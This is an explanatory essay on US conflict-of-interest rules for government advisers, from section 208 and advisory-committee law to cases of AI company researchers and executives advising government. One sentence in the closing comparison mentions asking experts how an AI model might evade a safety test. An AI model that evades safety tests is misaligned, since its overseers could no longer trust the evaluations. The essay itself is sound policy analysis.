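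It is unclear how often, if ever, the Commission certified that the national interest required an adviser to act for a contractor, or waived section 208 so that a committee member could discuss his own employer's business. Any certification had to appear in the Federal Register, but an individual waiver did not, although waivers mattered more to the quality of the Commission's advice. A scientist outside the programme could therefore learn that an adviser had permission to speak for his university, but had no right under the Act to know that the Commission had let him advise on the university's budget.

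## How the rules for government advisers changed and how well they work

Under the 1962 Act, advisers' committees could still meet in private and their waivers could stay secret. Congress and the executive branch have since changed the rules several times, exposing advisers to more scrutiny in some cases and making it easier for them to take part despite a conflict of interest in others.

### Balance and open meetings

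When Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, it was worried that committees were multiplying without oversight and that special interests had too much influence over officials, according to GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004). The Act covers almost any group that the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all its members are full-time federal employees. Each committee needs a charter, which generally expires after two years unless the agency or Congress renews it. With some exceptions, the committee must announce its meetings, hold them in public and make the minutes available.

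The Act regulates each committee as a whole. The members' points of view must be "fairly balanced", and neither the agency nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice. Berg took the balance requirement as a tacit admission that members would not be detached. The Act contains no conflict-of-interest rules for individual members, so an adviser with an outside employer had the same personal duties as before. A company's engineer can still argue for what suits the company, but usually has to do so in public and perhaps in front of someone who disagrees.

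Before the new Act, the General Advisory Committee (GAC) kept its letters secret and its minutes private. Open meetings would have let an outside physicist hear Rabi and Seaborg back their own laboratories in 1948, though the committee's discussions of weapons would presumably have stayed closed. The Commission operated under the new Act for only about two years. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of the durational provisions of §14(a)(l)(B)* (1974) concluded that two of the Commission's statutory committees could continue without the usual time limit, because their work was an integral part of a scheme that Congress had created.

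Balance has proved hard to enforce. Courts have given agencies wide discretion. Of nine departments and agencies that GAO examined, only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consistently collected the information needed to judge members' points of view. The standard financial disclosure form covered only the previous year and had no questions about who paid for a scientist's research or what the scientist had said publicly about the subject. An agency that relied on the form could easily miss a scientist's commitment to a line of research.

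### Advice that affects a whole industry

Section 208 keeps advisers out of particular matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. It plainly covered advice on one company's drug, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the Justice Department whether it also covered advice on a whole class of products. The FDA described three university scientists whose institutions had research grants from makers of drugs or medical devices. Each had stayed out of discussions about the firm that funded the grant but had advised on classes that included some of that firm's products. A fourth adviser had a large stake in a cattle feedlot and had discussed whether farmers should keep putting low doses of antibiotics in animal feed.

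The Office of Legal Counsel's *Advisory Committees—Food and Drug Administration—Conflicts of Interest* (1978) concluded that section 208 did cover such advice. The lawyers read "particular" as limiting the subject an adviser had to avoid, not the number of companies affected. They noted that section 208 does not require a matter to involve specific parties. They also reasoned that shareholders care mainly about their company's earnings, so a benefit to the whole industry can be worth as much to a firm as a competitor's failure.

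The effect on the adviser's firm still had to differ from the effect on the general public, so someone who merely bought aspirin could advise on its ingredients. The professors' cases were less clear than the feedlot owner's, because a university might have no financial interest in products unrelated to its research. But the Office of Legal Counsel thought that a scientist who played a leading part in company-funded research had much the same divided loyalty as a company employee.

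The same opinion softened the rule by interpreting the waiver power broadly. The statute based waivers on the size of the adviser's interest, but the lawyers relied on Kennedy's 1963 memorandum to allow a waiver even for a large interest, provided the advice was general and gave no particular firm an advantage. A company scientist could therefore still help write an industry-wide standard, but the lawyers insisted that the agency first examine the scientist's interests and decide in writing whether to grant the waiver.

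The Interior Department read the law differently, later telling the Justice Department that section 208 generally did not apply where an action affected many parties alike. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Scope of the Term "Particular Matter" Under 18 U.S.C. 208* endorsed the 1978 conclusion. It noted that the New York bar association's draft had exempted interests shared with a significant segment of the public, and that Congress had not adopted the exception. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*, an official still need not step aside from policy choices directed at a large and diverse group of people.

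### Members who speak for an interest group

Section 208 does not apply to a representative member, who speaks for an outside group such as an industry or a trade union. A special government employee gives independent judgement on the government's behalf, whereas the Office of Government Ethics' *Advisory Committee Members* says representatives are expected to represent "a particular bias". The distinction went back to Kennedy's memorandum of February 1962. In July 1982 the director of the Office of Government Ethics, J. Jackson Walter, sent agencies a memorandum on how to tell the two apart.

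Under Walter's guidance, anyone the government paid for advice was an employee, though travel expenses did not count as pay. A nomination from an outside organisation suggested that a member was a representative. A representative did not need the power to commit that organisation to anything.

These tests gave agencies wide discretion. An agency could appoint a chemical company's toxicologist, unpaid, as either a spokesman for the industry or an independent expert on poisons, and whether the conflict-of-interest laws applied depended on which it chose. Having both categories makes sense, because the other committee members know to discount an industry spokesman's advice. They lose that protection if the agency appoints someone as a representative and then asks for impartial advice.

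### Berg's study of agency practice

In the study he finished in May 1989, Berg examined how agencies used these categories. Senator John Glenn had asked agencies a year earlier how they classified committee members. Berg read the answers of 25 agencies and did interviews at about half a dozen. The government had 1,020 advisory committees with 21,236 members in fiscal year 1988, far too many for him to check each appointment, so he relied largely on what agencies reported about themselves.

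Most agencies put all or nearly all of their outside members in one category. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had over a fifth of all committee members, routinely appointed special government employees, and so did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Transportation Department classed every member as a representative, and Interior did so on all but one of its roughly 150 committees. Berg had the impression, which he admitted might be unfair, that only the Labor Department and the EPA tried to decide case by case. He found at least two instances in which an agency had, for convenience, classed members as representatives when they were obviously special government employees, though neither involved much potential for a conflict of interest.

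Agencies generally asked representatives for no financial information, while special government employees risked prosecution if they took part without a waiver. Some agencies handled waivers badly. The Defense Department was extremely reluctant to issue them. The President's AIDS Commission had held several public meetings before anyone realised that its members' ties to health care providers and research institutions might be conflicts of interest. The members' waivers came too late to protect them from criminal liability for those meetings.

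Berg argued that the rules should be strictest for the committees with the most influence on decisions. He thought these were the ones that reviewed grant applications or supplied technical expertise the government lacked, because officials could not easily check their advice. In his view, officials were less likely to defer to a committee that advised on broad policy, and could allow for a member's bias if they knew about it. He proposed that every member make the same basic disclosure, whatever their legal status. The agency would then decide, after consulting the Office of Government Ethics, which committees needed the full conflict-of-interest rules. He gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as an example of one that did.

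The Commission's record mostly fits his argument. It followed the GAC's advice on the Oak Ridge reactor within days but took more than a year to follow its advice on university research. The GAC is a difficult case for his proposal, because the same nine people advised on both general policy and rival laboratories. Classifying the whole committee by its main function would have made the rules too strict or too lenient for part of its work.

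### Waivers for advisers the government needs

Berg reported that officials doubted they could waive a large financial interest just because they badly needed the adviser. A presidential commission on ethics law had recommended allowing such waivers, and Congress amended section 208 later in 1989. An agency can now grant a waiver to a special government employee on an advisory committee if it certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. The amendment also made waivers available to the public on request.

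If the only three experts on a reactor design all work for companies that want to build it, an agency can now appoint them to a committee as long as an official signs a statement that the agency's need for them outweighs the conflict of interest.

Later regulations went further and exempted some interests that come from a committee member's outside job. The member needs no waiver for a matter that affects the employer only as one of a class. The exemption does not cover the member's own shares in the employer, but it relieved salaried experts of much of the practical burden of the 1978 opinion.

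The table shows how the changes affected a committee member who works for a drug company and owns no shares in it.

| Member's position | Advice on a standard for all makers of a type of drug | Advice on the employer's own drug |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee, after the 1978 opinion | Needs a waiver, which the agency may give for general advice | Needs a waiver, which is hard to justify |
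| Special government employee, after the 1989 amendment | Needs a waiver, which may rest on the need for the member | Needs a waiver, which may rest on the need for the member |
| Special government employee, under the later exemption | Needs no waiver if the employer is affected only as one of a class | Needs a waiver, as before |
| Representative member | Section 208 does not apply | Section 208 does not apply |

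### What government auditors found

Fifteen years after Berg's study, GAO found that agencies were still classifying committee members in bulk. By then about 950 committees had some 62,000 members, of whom only around 35 per cent were special government employees. The Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior appointed all or nearly all of their members as representatives, including scientists from whom they wanted independent advice. Some of these scientists were listed as representing a field such as biology or toxicology. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that this was generally improper, because an academic discipline is not an interest group.

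The Department of Energy's Biological and Environmental Research Advisory Committee is a close modern parallel to the GAC. The department, which inherited the Commission's laboratories, asked the committee's members for independent advice on research priorities and funding levels but classed them as representatives. It told them to step aside from anything that could directly affect their employers or investments but did not ask what those investments were.

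Members of an earthquake research committee at the Department of the Interior were confused about their role. The department had appointed them as representatives, but when they asked about their role at their first meeting in 2001, officials told them to advise on behalf of the government. In January 2004, the department decided to make them special government employees.

GAO blamed this misclassification partly on unclear guidance. The Office of Government Ethics replied that its guidance was clear and that agencies were ignoring it. GAO examined procedures in detail at only one committee per agency and did not judge whether any member had a conflict of interest. Its findings show that agencies skipped the checks, but they do not establish whether the advice was biased.

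Agencies have also had trouble keeping track of special government employees who work outside committees, as experts or consultants. At the end of 2014, 1,138 of the 40,424 special government employees were in this group. At four of the five agencies covered in GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2016), supervisors generally counted the days each person worked, while the fifth let people count their own. Agencies need an accurate count to apply the 60-day and 130-day limits properly.

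The Department of Health and Human Services could not reliably count such people. It told the auditors that it had 609 in 2013, but it had reported only 4 to the Office of Government Ethics. Most of the 609 supposedly worked at the FDA, whose own staff knew of one. By June 2023 the department could identify them reliably, according to GAO. The auditors also looked at 23 ethics reviews from 1998 to 2014 and found no problems specific to this group, so the poor records are not evidence that people were overstaying or breaking the rules.

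### Do financial ties go with votes?

The FDA's drug committees offer a better test of whether conflicts of interest affect advice, because their members disclose financial ties and vote in public. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covered 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Across all the meetings, 28 per cent of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1 per cent of members were absent because of a recusal.

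Lurie and colleagues found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at most meetings but not changed the majority at any of them. The researchers worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of industry influence, which might have hoped to find that conflicts did change majorities.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied a much larger set of votes in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the company, a member with such ties would have about a 60 per cent chance. Members who had served only on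 that company's advisory boards had odds about five times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

Neither study can prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company may hire a specialist who already favors its type of drug, and that specialist might have voted the same way without the fee. The studies also cover only disclosed ties, and votes don't show how much one member persuaded the others. Still, Pham-Kanter's results give agencies a reason to worry more about experts with ties to only one company than about those who work for the whole industry.

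### Are the rules too weak or too strict?

Critics argue that waivers and misclassification make the rules largely ineffective. In *Twisted Advice*, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group, argues that many committees still include members with significant financial conflicts despite clear official guidance. The auditors' evidence supports the complaint about misclassification. The complaint about waivers is harder to assess, because an agency may grant a waiver routinely or after carefully deciding that an expert is indispensable. The low rate of recusal at the FDA shows that members with conflicts commonly took part, but it does not show whether the agency was right to let them.

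Even correctly classified advisers have considerable freedom outside their committee work. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of Conflict of Interest Rules* (1990) that a member of a federal council on Social Security could lobby on behalf of private clients before the department the council advised, on policy issues the council was addressing. In 2010 the Obama administration formalised a policy of keeping registered lobbyists off advisory committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*. The policy did not cover scientists who occasionally speak for an employer.

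Others worry that strict rules drive away the best experts. Berg thought advisers were unlikely to be prosecuted for an innocent mistake, but that even an investigation would embarrass people who often served for little or no pay. An EPA official told GAO that asking unpaid representatives for financial details could discourage them from serving. The Senate committee behind the 1978 disclosure law, however, thought public disclosure would rightly deter some people whose finances could not stand scrutiny.

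Experts are scarce in some fields. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that for some committees they would struggle to find experts without grants from their own agencies. In 1980, the pool of nuclear safety experts was still small enough that a university professor on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was also a candidate for the President's Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Dual Membership of an Individual on Two Federal Advisory Committees* found no legal objection to his sitting on both.

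But none of this evidence shows how many good candidates refused to serve because of the conflict-of-interest rules. The EPA, NASA and Health and Human Services all recruited scientists as special government employees for work much like that of the Department of Energy's representatives. Agencies could therefore fill such committees under the rules, though they may have lost some of their first choices.

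Correct classification would also add only limited burdens. If Energy reclassified a university biologist as a special government employee, the biologist would have to file a confidential financial form but could usually still advise on matters that affected all universities alike. The biologist would need to recuse themselves from matters involving the university's own grant or get a waiver, but Energy already told its representatives to stay out of such matters. In a 2003 report on the National Institutes of Health, the National Academies recommended that a substantial share of a committee's scientists get most of their research money from somewhere other than the institute they advise. This would be a partial remedy for agencies that cannot avoid appointing their own grant recipients.

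## How the rules apply to AI company researchers who advise government

In February 2026 the Department of Energy named 21 people to a new committee advising its Office of Science. According to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026), they include William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models). Another member, Michael Mahoney, does AI research at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, formerly Glenn Seaborg's Radiation Laboratory.

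The Department of Energy (2026) promised that the committee would give "independent advice". Giving independent advice is the work of a special government employee, but GAO found that the department had classed its independent scientists as representatives. If the committee discusses what computers the national laboratories need, Dally's employer will have a stake in the answer, and whether he may take part depends on which status he has.

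### Five ways to advise

| Role | Typical work | Does section 208 apply? | Researcher's shares in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Sits on a committee or consults part time | Yes | Sale, exemption or waiver needed for matters that affect them |
| Representative member | Speaks for the company or industry | No | May keep them |
| Contractor | Tests models or writes a study for an agency | Generally no | Depends on the contract |
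| Reserve officer | Advises during short periods of duty | Yes, usually as a special government employee | As for a special government employee |
| Full-time official who has left the company | Runs or staffs a government office | Yes | Normally sells them |

A company researcher who explains a new model to officials on the company's behalf fits none of these, because the officials know that the researcher is an outsider making the company's case.

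Leaving the company removes most of the conflict because section 208 applies to present interests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the section does not require an official to stay out of a matter because of a past job. Someone who left a developer on Friday and sold every share could start writing testing rules for the whole industry, including the old employer, on Monday. For a year, a separate ethics regulation normally keeps the official out of matters in which the former employer is a party, such as a review of its latest model, unless the agency decides otherwise.

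Some researchers keep ties to their company when they leave for government. An official who is on leave and has been promised the old job back has an arrangement for future employment, so section 208 still covers the company's interests. C. Rogers McCullough, who left Monsanto only temporarily in 1956, would have been in this position. A company might also give a departing researcher shares that would otherwise have lapsed. If it does so outside an established company plan, the shares could count as what the Congressional Research Service calls an "extraordinary payment", which usually means two years of recusal from the company's own matters.

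Full-time officials also have a tax advantage. They can usually defer capital gains tax when they sell shares to remove a conflict, but Congress excluded special government employees from this relief.

### One researcher, three questions

Suppose a researcher works for a frontier AI developer and has shares in it worth $3 million. Two-thirds have vested, so the researcher owns them outright, and the rest will vest over two years if the researcher stays. An agency appoints the researcher as a special government employee to serve 12 days a year on an advisory committee.

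The committee first discusses a standard for testing powerful models before release. The standard names no companies, but it is still a particular matter because so few companies build such models. Section 208 therefore applies if the standard would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the developer's finances. A requirement for two months of tests before every release plainly would have that effect, while a glossary of testing terms probably would not.

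The law treats the researcher's two interests differently. The employer's interest falls under the exemption for committee members, as long as the standard affects the employer only as one of a class of developers. The exemption would not apply if the draft standard set a threshold that only the employer's next model was likely to cross.

That exemption does not cover the researcher's own shares. Another exemption covers small holdings in publicly traded companies but not in private ones, and for a long time its limit for general matters was only $25,000. The researcher therefore needs a waiver. Selling the vested shares would not be enough, because the researcher cannot yet sell the unvested ones. A cautious ethics official would ask for a waiver even if a lawyer argued that unvested shares are part of the job and so fall under the employment exemption, because their value depends on how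 the company performs as much as the value of vested shares does.

If the researcher serves on a committee, the agency can base that waiver on its need for them. If it hired the same person as an individual consultant, it would have to find that the financial interest was too small to affect the advice. That finding would be hard to justify for a $3 million interest that made up most of the researcher's wealth.

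The researcher should recuse themselves when the committee considers the employer's model. The law allows a waiver, but an agency could hardly justify one when other experts could run the same tests. The company can still send the researcher to answer the committee's questions as a company employee, provided the researcher has not worked on the matter as an adviser or passed the 60-day limit.

Reviewing a competitor's model is the hardest of the three cases. If a bad review could delay the model's release, the researcher's employer might win customers, and section 208 would require recusal or a waiver. If the committee is only comparing test methods on a model already on sale, the effect may be too speculative to count. Even then, the general duty of impartiality suggests that the researcher should not take part. Taking part would also let the researcher see the competitor's unpublished test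 results. A researcher who once worked for the competitor may still own shares in it.

The table compares this researcher with two others. The first two are special government employees on a committee.

| Question | Employee with shares | Employee without shares | Full-time official who left last month and sold all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| General testing standard | Waiver needed | Exempt if the employer is affected only as one of a class | May take part |
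| Employer's or former employer's model | Recusal | Recusal | Recusal for a year, unless the agency authorises otherwise |
| Competitor's model | Recusal or a waiver if the result would predictably affect the employer | The same | Usually may take part |

A full-time official who must recuse themselves from a review cannot hand it to a junior colleague and direct the work, because close supervision counts as taking part.

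### David Sacks and his waivers

The fullest public test of the waiver rules in AI involves David Sacks, an investor who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025. He served unpaid as a special government employee and kept his job at Craft.

The White House gave David Sacks two ethics waivers in March 2025. The first, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, so he could help write rules for the whole industry but not decide a matter involving one named company. The second, on AI, appeared online only in June, when Axios (2025) reported that he was divesting his holdings in xAI, Meta and similar companies.

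Sacks was an individual adviser, so the White House used the older test, based on the size of the interest. It reasoned that his remaining crypto investments were a small part of his assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren put this share at under 3.8 per cent in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). A percentage is a poor guide to temptation for someone that rich. If his investments came to $1 billion, 3.8 per cent would be $38 million, and he would still pass the test while the researcher with $3 million in shares would fail it.

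*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that Sacks kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had labelled only 11 of those 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, though 41 of the 438 had "AI" in their names. It said many of the software companies did not yet use AI materially in their main business but probably would. The Times's count may overstate the conflict, since by 2025 almost any software company could advertise an AI feature. But the public filings omitted the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, so an outsider could not check how much he stood to gain.

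Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She thought they lacked the rigorous analysis that would protect the public. Public Citizen's *Isn't That Special?* argues more broadly that the administration's use of special government employees creates ethics risks well beyond the best-known case, Elon Musk.

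Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments at a real cost to himself. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99 per cent of the holdings that could raise a concern. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. The claim that it found no conflict is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver. By Warren's account, the White House accepted in that waiver that his work could affect the value of his holdings. The law requires the White House to consult the ethics office about waivers but leaves the decision to the White House.

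The Times found policies that could help his investments, including support for military drones while he held stakes in drone makers, but it did not establish that he backed the policies for that reason. His spokeswoman called military AI an "obvious idea" for the government's plan, and he shared the President's enthusiasm for the industry. Adolphe Wenzell also shared Eisenhower's enthusiasm for private power, and the Supreme Court did not accept that as a defence, but Wenzell had no waiver.

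### How long Sacks served

Sacks had said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington, which would have taken him exactly to the 130-day limit. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter asking whether he had exceeded it. Someone working half-time since January would have served about 85 days by then, so Sacks could have exceeded the limit only by working well over half-time.

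*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that David Sacks's term ended in March 2026 because of the 130-day limit. Working 130 days over about fourteen months would have been lawful. He was to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but a senior presidential adviser told Fox Business that his AI role would continue (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*).

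Sacks kept his influence. On 21 May Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks raised the industry's concerns, according to sources in Cai, Haslett and Wendler's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (2026). The order that Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary government review of advanced models. In MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks welcomed a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, because companies could now comply without delaying new models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as a sign that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI.

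How long a pre-release review should last is very close to the first question in the worked example. A special government employee with a large stake in the companies under review would need a waiver to advise on that question. It is unclear whether Sacks was a special government employee in May, or whether his 2025 waivers still applied. As a committee member, he could now in principle receive a waiver based on the government's need for his services.

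### The President's science council

President Trump created the council in an order dated 23 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). In February 2026, members of Congress asked for more openness about the council in a letter from Representative Foushee's office (2026). Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

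Trump named 13 people to his science panel. All but one were leading technology executives and at least nine were billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. The panel included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. The only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. The American Institute of Physics called the membership a striking departure from earlier councils. Under President Biden, 20 of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies, according to R&D World.

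Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told R&D World that the council was rife with conflicts of interest. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has listed the members' financial interests. In the council's defence, it has no power to decide anything, its members' employers are publicly known, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more members soon. Sacks told Fox Business that the President wanted to "keep the pedal to the metal on everything tech", and executives are well placed to advise on that. The council was still on the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page in late October.

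Section 208 offers little protection here even if every member is a special government employee, because most of the council's natural subjects, such as research funding or technical education, are too broad to be particular matters. A rule on exports of advanced AI chips would be a particular matter because it affects few companies, so Huang could not advise on it without a waiver. For the broad subjects, the only relevant safeguard is the legal requirement of balance, which is hard to enforce.

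### The Homeland Security board and the Army's executives

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board that included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, alongside civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The obvious objection was that companies would be advising on their own responsibilities. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas answered that the members understood the board was not there to develop their business.

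That November the department published a voluntary framework, based on the board's work, that suggested what developers, cloud companies and operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure should each do. Voluntary guidance suited the companies, but the department had no general power to regulate AI developers, so a disinterested board might have recommended much the same. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's.

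In June 2025 the Army tried another route, commissioning four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief then advising Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported that they would serve about 120 hours a year. That is about 15 working days, much the same time as a member of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) served.

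Section 202 generally treats a reserve officer on short training duty as a special government employee, so section 208 still applies to that officer. Critics pointed out that Palantir was already a large Army supplier, and within days OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The Army responded, according to the Journal, that the four would not work on projects involving their employers, share information with them or take part in anything that could profit them.

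The promise sounds stricter than the statute, but it is harder to keep than it looks. An officer can recommend that the Army use more AI for planning without mentioning any company, even though his employer may sell AI for that purpose. Outsiders also cannot see which projects the four have worked on. Someone who learns what the Army will need next year cannot forget it when he returns to his company. Isaac Harter had the same advantage of inside knowledge when he toured the Commission's plants in 1948.

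### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its staff test AI models, partly under voluntary agreements with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024.

The centre's permanent staff are federal employees and subject to the full rules. Without a waiver, they cannot test a model while owning a significant stake in the company that made it. The rules for outside experts depend on how the centre engages them. A part-time consultant with a federal appointment is a special government employee. The centre can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act from universities and some non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies. Section 208 applies to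 borrowed staff while they serve, even though their home institution may still pay them.

The centre's first public dispute over an appointment came in March 2024, when VentureBeat reported that some of the standards agency's staff opposed the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They reportedly objected to his association with effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a grave danger to humanity. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, appointed him head of AI safety in April and said the institute needed the country's top talent. The objection fell outside conflict-of-interest law, which covers only financial interests.

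More recently, Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* found apparent conflicts of interest among more than a quarter of Trump's senior appointees there. The count covers political appointees across the department, so it is not evidence about the people who run the tests, but those appointees control the centre's budget and priorities. The Commission's hazards staff faced similar pressure from above in the 1950s.

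### Europe bars company researchers, and Britain hires them

The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise its regulators. Article 68 requires each expert to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which can exclude a researcher who works for an AI company. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. They can alert the EU's AI Office when they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the Union.

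A company employee therefore cannot join, even if the panel needs someone who has trained a large model. The declarations still matter because many of the eligible experts work at universities, which also take research money from companies. A similar rule in 1956 would have excluded anyone from Monsanto or the laboratories from a reactor safety committee, and the Commission would have found the committee almost impossible to fill. The EU can try such a rule because useful AI research is also done outside the leading companies.

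Most of the people who work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are civil servants. The Civil Service Code requires them to be objective and impartial, and they must declare relevant interests. Several senior researchers came from frontier AI developers, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. When the investor Ian Hogarth agreed to chair the institute's forerunner in 2023, the government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building frontier AI models. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, sold his largest AI holdings but kept hundreds of smaller ones.

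The British approach gives the government recent inside knowledge from people who no longer work for AI companies. It depends on persuading them to accept a civil service salary, and their knowledge goes out of date within a year or two. Some of them may also hope to return to the companies they test.

### How far the atomic comparison holds

The argument that expertise is scarce also applies to AI, with the same limits. People who have trained or tested the largest models mostly work for a few companies, or recently did. Government therefore has good reason to ask them how a model might evade a safety test, but little reason to ask them how long a government review should last, since economists, lawyers and engineers from other regulated industries also know about the effects of delay. The argument is weakest for the science council, because the White House mostly chose executives and investors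 over the scientists whose knowledge is supposed to be scarce. Meanwhile, the administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who volunteered to advise on research, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026).

Secrecy also affects AI researchers who advise government, but their employers own the secrets. The Commission owned most of the secret information its advisers knew, so a cleared physicist could tell it anything. An AI researcher who tells an advisory committee about a company's training methods or unpublished test results may be breaking a contract with the employer, and the government may not know enough to ask about them.

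The largest difference is financial. Most of the GAC's academic members had an institutional stake, and Rabi would not have become richer if Brookhaven had got the bigger accelerator. An AI researcher may own shares that lose value if a testing rule delays a product. The closest parallel among the atomic scientists is Fermi's patent claim.

This difference makes the AI researcher's conflict easier for the law to deal with, because shares can be listed, valued and, once vested, sold. Section 208 works well for a shareholding, though it worked poorly for a professor's loyalty to a laboratory.

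The contrast is not complete, because AI companies also want government contracts and some atomic advisers worked for companies with shareholders. Owning shares also does not show which way a researcher will lean. A researcher at a large developer might oppose an expensive test because it would cut profits, or support it because smaller competitors could not afford it. The researcher might also sincerely believe that the models are dangerous. An official who knows about the shares therefore still has to judge the argument.

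### Can an employee speak freely?

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly deal with advisers who might say what helps their employer. An employed adviser might also keep quiet about what hurts it.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why this is a practical worry. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was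 part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who was right. A company has to protect some information, and an employee who reveals it may deserve dismissal even if the motive was good. METR is also not a government body, so the company was not punishing a federal adviser. But whoever was right, the dismissal could make researchers still at such a company more careful, because saying less is safer when they are unsure what they may disclose.

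Unvested shares add to the pressure, because the researcher in the example must stay employed for two more years to receive $1 million. A waiver would cover the effect of a testing standard on the share price, but not the risk that frank testimony could cost the researcher the job. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents threatened even the vested equity of departing employees if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, apologised for the provision and promised to remove it.

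Fermi and Rabi were better protected than AI company researchers are. They were eminent professors, and Columbia was unlikely to dismiss Rabi for telling the Commission that Brookhaven could manage with a smaller machine. An AI researcher whose company has many competitors can find another job, but may not get the same access to the models that made their advice valuable.

An agency can ease some of this by agreeing in writing with the employer, before the appointment, on what the researcher may discuss. This protects the researcher but lets the company influence what the government hears. The agency would do better to ask the company formally for facts about a particular model, have its own staff check the answers, and ask the researcher general questions about how such models behave.
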